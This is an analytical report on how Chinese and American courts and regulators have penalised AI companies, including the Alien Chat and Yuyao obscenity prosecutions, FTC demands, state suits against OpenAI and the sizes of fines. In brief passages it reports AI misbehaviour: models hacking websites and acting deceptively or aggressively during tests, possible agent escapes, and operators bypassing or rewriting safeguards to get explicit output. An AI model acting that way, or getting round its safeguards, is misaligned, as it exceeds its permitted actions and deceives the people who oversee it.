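Criminal courts have imposed much harsher punishments. Two people in Shanghai ran Alien Chat, a companion app, on a foreign company's language model, which made them deployers. The app opened in 2023, and by April 2024 it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000). Police arrested the two after users reported the app, and the service closed.

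Police examiners took a random sample of 150 paying users and 12,495 of their chats. They classified 3,618 of the chats, or 29%, as obscene, and found at least one such chat for 141 of the 150 users (Yangtse Evening Post). Because the sample included only paying users, it is weak evidence about the 92,000 users who never paid.

In September 2025 a district court convicted the two of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The main issue was the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a user types anything. The defendants' prompt told the model to expect "graphic violence, dark topics and explicit sexual content", according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The court found that the model would not have kept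 producing obscene text if the defendants hadn't repeatedly changed this prompt.

The court also counted the defendants' failure to follow the generative AI measures against them. Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*, reports that they knew about the measures but neither carried out a security assessment nor filed with the authorities. The measures contain no fine of their own, but the failure to follow them contributed to two people's prison sentences.

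Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the defendants, argued that his client had changed the prompt to make the chatbot livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. The foreign model already tended to produce sexual content, and users steered their own private conversations towards it. Zhou thought regulators should have started with a warning or an order to correct the problem. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that if the developers only helped users to make pornography, it is strange to punish them and not charge the users.

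The appeal court in Shanghai adjourned the first hearing in January 2026 and heard an expert in May. The defence had asked to call its own expert, but Zhou said the court chose the expert, who testified mainly on whether the model had obvious defects (网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026)). In a final judgment on December 3, 2026, the court kept both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit.

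Officials had disagreed about the offence from the start. Beijing News reports that police detained one defendant for producing obscene material, prosecutors charged the defendants with disseminating it, and the first court convicted them of producing it. The appeal court decided that they had done both. Other operators will struggle to know exactly where the limits are, although few could now believe that private chats are safe from prosecution.

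A second case suggests that Alien Chat wasn't a one-off. A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, fined six people and sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Their leader had been a senior AI programmer at a large Chinese games company. The group bypassed a model's safeguards and sold sexual chats and images through a platform outside China. The service generated more than 370,000 still images but collected only about $24,000. None of the six appealed, so the judgment is final (Legal Daily).

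The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within the system the defendants had built, which gave the defendants effective control over the output. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge, added that courts should give somewhat less weight to the number of images when sentencing, because an AI model can easily produce thousands.

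The reasoning in both cases should reassure the companies that train leading models. Zhu described an ordinary model as a general tool with built-in safety filters, which the defendants had turned into a criminal tool. That is quite different from installing filters that sometimes fail to block a user's request. A developer would face a greater legal risk if it removed its own filters to attract paying users, and so would the managers who approved the removal.

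The Yuyao case also shows that the authorities can prosecute the people in China who run a service offered only to foreign users, even though the filing rules don't cover such a service.

### Copyright and fake reviews

Civil courts have ordered AI companies to pay small sums. The best-known rulings concern the superhero Ultraman. In one, a Guangzhou court ordered the operator to pay 10,000 yuan and stop infringing.

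*Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026) discusses this ruling alongside judgments from Zhejiang and Shanghai. All of these cases concern whether an AI platform can use the "safe harbour" that protects ordinary internet services. Under that rule, a website that hosts users' uploads can usually avoid paying damages if it removes infringing material promptly after the owner complains. The rule is harder to apply when the platform's own software makes the picture.

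In a Hangzhou case, users of a platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models, which other people could use to generate more pictures of the character. The city's courts held the platform liable for helping users infringe, awarded 30,000 yuan (about $4,400), and upheld the decision on appeal. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, explains that courts may hold a platform responsible when it profits from the infringement and lacks reasonable controls, such as filters and a complaints system. Courts have been reluctant to demand more from a platform that has little control over what users do.

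These awards look less lenient when measured per work. The Guangzhou sum is about twice the ordinary American minimum of $750 in statutory damages per work, and the Hangzhou sum is more than the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay. The comparison is rough, because a popular superhero is probably worth more than most books. The cases differ mainly in the number of works covered, since Anthropic's settlement covered 482,460 works and each of these Chinese cases was about a single character.

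Neither ruling addressed whether a leading developer may train on copyrighted works without permission. The Guangzhou operator offered a service to the public, and in the Hangzhou case, users had supplied the pictures for the add-on models.

The largest civil award came from a dispute between businesses. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two AI service providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) for unfair competition, because their service mass-produced fake product endorsements. Chinese companies can therefore face lawsuits from other businesses even when regulators take no action. In the similar American case of Rytr, the FTC set aside its own order.

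### False answers and users' liability

In June 2025 a man asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he challenged it, the chatbot repeated the claim, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan in damages, according to Sixth Tone.

The court dismissed his claim in January 2026. It held that a chatbot isn't a legal person and can't make a promise on its developer's behalf. It also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but a person who sues over a service has to show that the provider was at fault, and a wrong answer alone doesn't prove that. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

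Liang describes the courts' approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". This closely follows the generative AI measures, whose final version dropped the draft's requirement that output be true and accurate. A developer that warns users clearly and takes reasonable steps to reduce errors has a good defence.

The defence has limits when a false answer damages somebody's reputation. In a case reported in June 2026, the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court held an AI provider liable for a defamatory answer but did not make providers liable for every error (MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026)). OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), an automated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes what may be the same dispute, in which Baidu's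 AI falsely stated that a lawyer had gone to prison and a court ordered the company to apologise. If the summary is correct, this is one of the few Chinese judgments against a company that trains leading models.

The same summary mentions an AI search platform that showed links to pirated television programmes. The court excused the platform because it had acted promptly to fix the problem and hadn't intended to infringe.

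Courts can also shift responsibility to users. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user who had made AI-generated videos about a dead livestreaming host. The videos falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and that the host's agency had demanded 15 hours of streaming a day. The agency sued over the damage to its reputation. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the user had to apologise and pay compensation but does not give the amount.

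The court held that people must check AI-generated material before they publish it, and it counted the missing AI label against the user. The developer of the video tool was not a defendant, so the ruling doesn't excuse developers from liability. But it makes suing the user simpler for victims than suing the developer when the user has knowingly published a falsehood.

### The published cases side by side

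The table lists the main cases in which regulators or courts imposed a sanction or publicly named a company. "None announced" means that no sum became public, though a company may still have paid.

| Company or service | Rule or legal claim | Sanction or outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers of leading models** | | | |
| ByteDance (Jianying, Maoxiang, Jimeng) | Cybersecurity Law; generative AI and labelling measures | Talks, correction orders, warnings, penalties on staff | None announced |
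| Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (Qingyan) | Rules on personal data | Public naming | None announced |
| Baidu | Defamation | Apology ordered by a court | None announced |
| **Other companies and operators** | | | |
| Sichuan mini-program | Labelling and security assessment | Service taken offline | None announced |
| Jiangsu model-access websites | Security assessment | Correction order and warning | None announced |
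| Shanghai Entropy Cloud | Unfair competition | Fine | 62,692.70 yuan |
| Alien Chat | Criminal law on obscene material | Prison for two people: four years and 18 months | None announced |
| Yuyao image service | Criminal law on obscene material | Prison for six people, plus fines | Amount not announced |
| Guangzhou Ultraman case | Copyright | Order to stop; compensation | 10,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou Ultraman case | Copyright | Compensation | 30,000 yuan |
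| Two AI writing services | Unfair competition | Compensation | 100,000 yuan |

Regulators and courts chose most of these cases for publication, so they should not be treated as a representative sample. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* explains that Chinese courts publish "typical cases" to educate the public and guide lower courts. A regulator that wants companies to take labelling seriously has a reason to publicise a labelling case, even if it handles other violations more often. In 2025 cyberspace authorities issued about six warnings or fines a day, but they describe only a handful of cases in detail.

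Mild sanctions probably go unreported more often than severe ones. In 2022 the CAC announced its fine of about 8 billion yuan against the ride-hailing company Didi. Alibaba and Baidu, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, would have to tell investors about a penalty of that size, but a regulatory talk can stay private. Leading developers may therefore have received many more talks and warnings than the public knows about, but they are unlikely to have paid very large fines in secret.

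## Whom American regulators and state attorneys general have punished

Chinese regulators have completed thousands of small cases but have rarely punished the companies that train leading models. American authorities have brought far fewer cases over AI, but in 2026 eleven states sued OpenAI and the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. Almost none of the American actions have produced a decision yet.

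### The FTC's earlier AI orders

The FTC brought AI cases for years before it brought any about chatbots. Some of the companies it pursued had trained a model on people's data, some had used a model on their customers, and some had only made false claims about a model.

Everalbum, the photo storage company that agreed in 2021 to delete its algorithms, was a developer. It told users that its app would apply facial recognition only if they switched the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was already on for most users and that they could not turn it off. The company was also using faces from users' photos to build a recognition system for business customers. Everalbum paid nothing, as is usual for a first offence under Section 5.

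In May 2023, Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty to settle a case over its voice assistant, Alexa, which the Justice Department had brought on the FTC's behalf. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely, partly to improve its speech recognition, and had failed to delete data when parents asked. The government could seek a penalty because the case involved the children's privacy law. Amazon denied breaking the law. The settlement also barred it from improving its products with recordings that parents had asked it to delete.

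The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from outside suppliers to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed or searched innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 Rite Aid, by then bankrupt, accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It also had to delete the system's photos and any algorithms developed from them.

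DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. The FTC also issued an order against Rytr, another small company that sold an AI tool, but later set it aside.

Amazon is the only one of these companies that now trains large language models. Its case shows that the FTC can get money from a large developer over training data when a specific rule covers that data. No such federal rule protects adults' conversations with a chatbot.

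### The 2023 inquiry into OpenAI

In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published a 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency asked how the company trained its models and what it did when ChatGPT made false statements about real people. It also asked about a bug that had shown some users other people's chat titles and payment details. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would work with the agency.

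The FTC has not announced a complaint, a settlement or a decision to close the inquiry. It may have dropped the matter quietly, or the review ordered by the AI Action Plan may have ended it. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the agency's current investigation to the summer of 2026, which suggests that it is a new case.

Three years is a long time even for the FTC, which took about sixteen months to go from confirming its investigation of Facebook in 2018 to reaching the $5 billion settlement. That case was easier in one respect, because Facebook was already under an FTC order and could be fined for violating it. A first offence by OpenAI would probably have brought no fine. The FTC's silence is therefore consistent with forbearance, but also with a judgement that the case was not worth the effort.

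The FTC came closer to acting against Snap, whose chatbot, My AI, relied partly on OpenAI's technology. In January 2025 the agency said it had reason to believe Snap was breaking the law and had referred a complaint to the Justice Department. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair a few days later, dissented. The Justice Department had not announced a lawsuit by September, when the FTC included Snap in a study of chatbots.

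### The 2025 study orders

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Because Meta owns Instagram, the orders covered six corporate groups, four of which train leading models.

The FTC issued the orders under a power that it says covers studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose", so they were not enforcement. Companies have to answer even if the FTC does not suspect them of anything. The agency asked the companies how they make money from users' engagement, design chatbot characters, enforce age limits and use what people reveal in conversation. Their answers could still give the agency a reason to open a case later.

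All three commissioners voted for the study. Ferguson called protecting children online a top priority and said "so is fostering innovation in critical sectors of our economy". A study suited both aims because it put the companies on notice without threatening any of them with a penalty.

### The October 2026 demands

The FTC went further on October 14, 2026, when it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News without giving details. According to a single unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

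The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively during tests. A week earlier, President Trump's new AI task force, which Ferguson co-chairs, had told the whole industry to report such incidents and fix them immediately.

Consumer protection law fits this problem poorly. If a model breaks into a stranger's website during a test, the website's owner has a grievance, but the developer has not necessarily misled or harmed its own customers. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC might still build a case by comparing what a company told customers about the safety of its products with what its staff knew. If a company advertised its agents as secure while its internal records described repeated escapes, that would be ordinary deception. An incident that exposed customers' data could also count as an unfair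 practice.

The demands do not establish that either company broke the law, as International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out. A company can ask the commissioners to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

An investigation can still harm a company. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the same day the company was presenting its planned share sale to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The company had also told investors to expect it to receive a disproportionate share of the government's scrutiny.

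It is less clear whether Washington treats the leading companies equally. The FTC said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony, but it named only Anthropic. However, OpenAI received the same kind of document demand on the same day, and both companies had disclosed incidents, which gave the agency a nonpolitical reason to start with them.

### Eleven states against OpenAI

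The states moved faster than the FTC. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had advised a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Lawsuit against OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman claims company concealed serious risks*. On June 1 Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman, which his office called the first of its kind by a state. Ten more states had sued by mid-November.

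| State | Filed (2026) | Main legal basis | Money sought | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | Consumer protection law; negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation, plus damages | Altman is personally a defendant |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | October 14 | Consumer protection laws; also privacy law in Montana | Depends on each state's law | Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents |
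| Texas | October 23 | Consumer protection law; children's online safety law | Up to $10,000 per violation of the consumer law | Altman is personally a defendant |
| Oregon | November 17 | Consumer protection law | At least $2.035 billion, plus civil penalties | Relies on tests of ChatGPT's version for teenagers |

Everything the states say about OpenAI's conduct is still an allegation.

### Promises of safety

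The states mainly claim that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it knew otherwise. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The Attorney General also objects to advertisements that showed ChatGPT helping to run a farm or manage someone's health without mentioning that its answers can be wrong.

Bernard and Hendrix describe further allegations from the eight October suits, including that OpenAI used its non-profit origins to look trustworthy and never kept a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The states also say it rated its app as suitable for users of 12 or 13 and up, although some safeguards were easy to get around.

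Of these statements, a promise that a particular safeguard works is more useful in court than a claim that safety is core to a company's mission, because somebody can test the promise. American judges usually treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable customer relies on, and the claim about the mission comes close to that.

Oregon's case is stronger in this respect. OpenAI had released ChatGPT for Teens, which lets parents link their accounts to a child's and receive safety alerts. *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* (Megaw, 2026) summarises tests the state cites from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Accounts registered to adults did not reliably switch to the teenage protections, even when testers wrote that they were 13. More than a dozen newly linked accounts at first sent parents no alerts, although accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations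 did.

The group also sent 201 messages that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a medical referral. ChatGPT offered a resource in 74% of cases, named a crisis hotline in 23%, and encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult in 94%. These were test messages, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT fails real teenagers. A safeguard that works three times out of four is not deceptive in itself, so the state has to show that OpenAI led parents to expect more.

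A deception claim also does not depend on any particular death. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific incident in the state prompted the suit.

### Children's data

Florida also alleges that OpenAI collects personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Anyone can start a conversation without an account, so the company receives data before a child or parent has agreed to anything. A child who registers can enter a false date of birth. Florida says tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13.

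Florida argues that breaking the federal children's privacy law is an unfair practice under Florida law, and its complaint disclaims any federal claim. By suing only under state law, Florida avoids giving the FTC a role in the case. Under the federal law, a state has to sue in federal court and notify the FTC, which can then intervene. States also can't bring a federal children's privacy case against a company while the FTC has its own case against that company over the same violation.

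OpenAI could argue that the federal law doesn't cover ChatGPT. The law applies to services directed at children and to companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. ChatGPT is a general-audience service with a minimum age of 13, and knowing that some children lie about their age may not amount to knowing which users are children. OpenAI could also argue that the federal law overrides state claims based on the same duties. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Jones v. Google*, a case about YouTube, but Florida's courts don't have to follow it.

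Texas relies on a state law that gives parents tools to supervise their children's accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it, and that OpenAI does not confirm who a supposed parent is. However, the law as passed in 2023 covers services on which users can interact with one another and post content for others to see. OpenAI can argue that a private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that description.

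Private plaintiffs are bringing similar claims. On October 13, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in California over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

### Harmful answers

All the suits describe dangerous answers, but most of the states use those answers to show that OpenAI's safety claims were false. The examples include answers that encouraged suicide and violence, gave bad medical advice or reinforced users' delusions. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that ChatGPT has written suicide notes for children.

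Florida goes further and asks the court to hold OpenAI liable for the answers themselves. It alleges negligence and also claims that ChatGPT is a defective product that came without adequate warnings. The second claim depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes OpenAI's defence in three private suits over the Florida State University shooting. The company argued that it isn't responsible when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot, and that ChatGPT is not a product. If Florida's courts agree that ChatGPT is not a product, the state will lose its two product liability claims. Its consumer protection claims would survive, because consumer protection law also covers services.

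Iowa's claim about autonomous agents is more unusual because it concerns how OpenAI tested its systems. The states cite the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa will have to explain how testing before a product's release can deceive or harm the state's consumers.

### How the states reach their totals

Because states seek civil penalties for each violation, the largest uncertainty is often how many violations a court will count.

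The maximum penalty on Florida's claim about children's data depends on how the court counts violations. If, for example, the court finds that OpenAI unlawfully collected data from 20,000 children under 13 and counts each child as a violation, the maximum is 20,000 × $10,000, or $200 million. If it treats the whole practice as a single violation, the maximum is $10,000. Florida can collect only for wilful violations, but it need only show that the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

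States also count violations differently. Iowa allows penalties of up to $40,000 per violation, four times Florida's maximum, but under its statute, repeating the same conduct to more people does not by itself create separate violations. A misleading advertisement that a million Iowans saw might therefore cost OpenAI no more than one that a single person saw.

In their court papers, Florida says that it seeks more than $50,000 and Texas more than $1 million. Plaintiffs state such amounts to show that the case belongs in a particular court or category rather than to estimate the eventual demand, which can be far higher.

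Oregon, by contrast, describes its figure of $2.035 billion as a minimum for damages, with civil penalties on top. Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation. Megaw reports that the state says it has already suffered financial harm and expects further costs. News accounts of the suit do not explain how the state arrived at the total. Oregon says ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users there. If the number were 500,000, the demand would be about $4,070 per user.

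The state can ask for a penalty because OpenAI misled people, but to recover $2 billion in damages it will probably have to show that the losses were real and that OpenAI's conduct caused them. The size of the demand is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI will pay.

### Demands to control new models

Some of the orders the states want could affect OpenAI more than the money. In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

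Texas is seeking similar restrictions. It has asked a court to make OpenAI block minors and get approval for any new model from a court-appointed evaluator (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The approval requirement would resemble China's system of approval before release, but would apply to only one company. A judge may hesitate to create a licensing scheme that the legislature never enacted, and OpenAI would have strong reasons to appeal. But such an order would threaten OpenAI's business far more directly than a fine.

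### OpenAI's answer and the first ruling

OpenAI has said keeping communities safe is a "top priority". After the October suits, a spokesperson said the company would keep working with experts and adding safeguards. The spokesperson also pointed to its parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for younger users. These measures may help OpenAI's defence, but a state can also use them as evidence that the company could have introduced them earlier.

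The only reported ruling in the state suits is about which court should hear Florida's case. OpenAI wanted a federal court, presumably because of the allegations based on the federal children's privacy law. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling does not decide whether any of Florida's allegations are true, but it matters for the other states because federal courts can gather similar cases from around the country before one judge. If the suits stay in state courts, OpenAI may have to defend itself before local juries in eleven places, each with its own laws.

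### Shared lawyers and political motives

The eleven suits are weaker evidence of independent enforcement than their number suggests, because many share lawyers. Ashley Keller, a private lawyer, appears on Florida's complaint and also represents Texas. Both states accuse OpenAI of "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users", and their complaints share other passages almost word for word. The eight October suits also have lawyers in common. The earlier calculation of a 92% chance that at least one state would sue assumed that each attorney general decides independently, but one law firm can persuade several states at once with the same legal theory, or persuade none.

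Shared lawyers make enforcement cheaper. A small state that could not match OpenAI's legal budget can build on lawsuits that others have prepared, and outside lawyers in such cases often work for a share of any money recovered. Each court will decide under its own state's law, so a defeat in one state would not end the cases in the others.

Politics may have influenced the choice of target. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate when he sued. Klibanoff notes that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual deepfakes made with the Grok chatbot. California had opened an investigation into the deepfakes. If Paxton was sparing a donor, his forbearance had nothing to do with the race with China, which is the reason for forbearance in the third view.

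The attorneys general of Arizona and Oregon, both Democrats, make much the same accusations as their nine Republican colleagues, so partisanship does not explain all the suits.

### No penalty yet for a chatbot's answers

By early December 2026, no American court or agency had penalized a developer of leading AI models for something its chatbot said. None had penalized a company for how it gathered data to train a chatbot, either. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books came from a private lawsuit, and no court entered a final judgment that the company had broken the law.

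The answer changes if one counts claims about older products, because Amazon, Meta and Google all train large language models. Amazon paid its $25 million over recordings that helped to train speech recognition. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over claims that Facebook had captured people's facial data without consent. Google agreed in 2025 to pay the state $1.375 billion over location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. The settlement that Meta reached in August 2026, over teenagers' use of social media, also concerned older products.

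The table lists the main public actions that regulators and attorneys general have taken over AI or personal data against companies that train leading models, defined broadly to include Amazon.

| Stage | Company | Action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study** | Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | FTC orders on chatbots and children, 2025 | No accusation against any company |
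| **Investigation** | OpenAI | FTC demand on training data, false statements and security, 2023 | No public outcome |
| | OpenAI | Florida criminal investigation, April 2026 | No charges reported |
| | OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC demands on safety incidents, October 2026 | No complaint announced |
| | xAI | California investigation of Grok images, 2026 | No penalty reported |
| **Complaint** | OpenAI | Suits by eleven states, June to November 2026 | No ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law |
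| **Settlement** | Amazon | FTC and Justice Department, Alexa recordings, 2023 | $25 million |
| | Meta | Texas, facial data, 2024 | $1.4 billion |
| | Google | Texas, location and biometric data, 2025 | $1.375 billion |
| **Final judgment after a trial** | None over a chatbot's answers or training data | | |

The state suits are too recent for the lack of penalties to mean much. Texas reached its settlement with Meta almost two and a half years after suing over facial data, while the oldest suit against OpenAI was only six months old. At the same pace, Florida's case would end in late 2028.

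## Whether the penalties are large enough to matter

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, or roughly $137 million a day and $95,000 a minute. A $1 million fine would equal about ten and a half minutes of revenue, and the $53,088 that the FTC can seek for one violation of an order would equal about 34 seconds. Oregon is demanding $2.035 billion, or about fifteen days of revenue, but it hasn't proved its case.

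Comparing a penalty with a company's revenue shows how much the company would notice it, but whether breaking a rule is profitable depends on what the company gains by it. A developer saves very little by leaving labels off AI-generated pictures, so even a small fine might deter it if regulators imposed it often. Millions of pirated books are worth far more to a developer, so a fine of that size would not stop it from pirating them.

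### What the Chinese maximums mean for large and small developers

Alibaba took in about 996 billion yuan in the year to March 2025, mostly from shopping and cloud computing, or about 1.9 million yuan a minute. The top fine under the Cybersecurity Law, 10 million yuan, equals about five minutes of that revenue, and the fixed maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law, 50 million yuan, equals about 26 minutes.

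The privacy law's alternative maximum penalty is 5% of annual revenue, or about 18 days of revenue. For Alibaba, that would be about 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion), a thousand times the fixed maximum.

A fine with a fixed maximum can hurt a small developer much more than a large one. Zhipu, which makes the chatbot Qingyan, had revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024. A fine of 10 million yuan would have equalled 12 days of that revenue, and a fine of 50 million yuan 58 days. Zhipu has grown since, but it is still far smaller than Alibaba. A Chinese regulator that relied on fixed fines would threaten start-ups and have little effect on the largest companies, even if it didn't intend to favour anyone.

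### The largest payments so far

The CAC has used the percentage fine against a large technology company, though not over generative AI. In July 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). It said Didi had committed 16 violations, including taking almost 12 million screenshots from users' phones and collecting 107 million pieces of facial recognition data. The fine was 4.6% of Didi's 2021 revenue, or 17 days' worth, which was close to the legal ceiling.

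The CAC also fined Didi's chairman, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each, the most the privacy law allows for an individual. Cheng's shares in Didi were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the personal fine was mainly a public rebuke. The regulator did not announce a ban on either of them holding senior posts.

Other measures probably hurt Didi more than the fine. In July 2021, days after Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC stopped it from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. Registration resumed only in January 2023. Didi's revenue fell by about 33 billion yuan in 2022, four times the fine, although pandemic lockdowns also kept passengers at home. Didi had reportedly gone ahead with the share sale after the CAC urged it to wait, so other companies may have learned more about the risk of defying the regulator than about the need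 to protect personal data.

Texas's privacy settlements with Meta and Google were each slightly larger in dollars than Didi's fine but much smaller relative to revenue. Meta's settlement, over facial data, equaled about three days of its revenue, with payments spread over five years. Google's equaled about a day and a half of revenue.

In August 2026, Meta settled a case over the safety of children on social media for up to $17.1 billion, part of which depends on how its rivals behave. The full amount would be about a month of Meta's revenue, or more than a quarter of its 2025 profit. The case did not concern how Meta trains its AI models or what its chatbots say, but it shows that American plaintiffs can win a sum large enough to matter even to Meta's shareholders.

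| Company and matter | Stage | Sum | Annual revenue used | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alexa recordings | Settlement, 2023 | $25 million | $575 billion (2023) | 23 minutes |
| Google, Texas privacy claims | Settlement, 2025 | $1.375 billion | $350 billion (2024) | 1.4 days |
| Meta, Texas facial data | Settlement, 2024 | $1.4 billion | $165 billion (2024) | 3 days |
| OpenAI, Oregon's claims | Demand, 2026 | $2.035 billion | $50 billion (late 2026) | 15 days |
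| Didi, personal data | Regulator's penalty, 2022 | 8.026 billion yuan | 174 billion yuan (2021) | 17 days |
| Facebook, breach of an FTC order | Settlement, 2019 | $5 billion | $71 billion (2019) | 26 days |
| Meta, children on social media | Settlement, 2026 | Up to $17.1 billion | $201 billion (2025) | Up to 31 days |
| Anthropic, pirated books | Settlement, 2025 | $1.5 billion | $5 billion (upper forecast for 2025) | About 110 days |

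Anthropic's settlement is the only completed payment in the table that concerns generative AI, and it is by far the largest relative to revenue. Anthropic could still afford it because investors kept funding the company. When a developer spends more than it earns, its ability to afford a penalty depends more on the cash it can raise than on its revenue.

### How Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI ran out of such money. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021 to let people talk with chatbot characters, from cartoon figures to supposed therapists. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). In 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology and rehired both founders. Much of that money went to shareholders.

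In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, and other families followed. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that several states began investigating after the first suit, and that investigators, rather than a court, identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by November 25. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit. It also introduced a new system for checking ages. The company cited regulators' questions as one reason for the changes (Fortune, 2025).

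In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to young users, including two suicides (Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). The personal injury law firm Wisner Baum counts five suits from four states and says the terms are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't compare the payments with the companies' revenue.

Kentucky sued Character.AI the next day, alleging that the company preyed on children and led them to harm themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first case any state had brought over harm from a chatbot.

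On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

### Did the lawsuits cause the bankruptcy?

The lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the company was losing too much money to survive for long even without them. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Its chief executive, Colin Adams, listed legal problems first in a public statement, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal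 and operational woes*).

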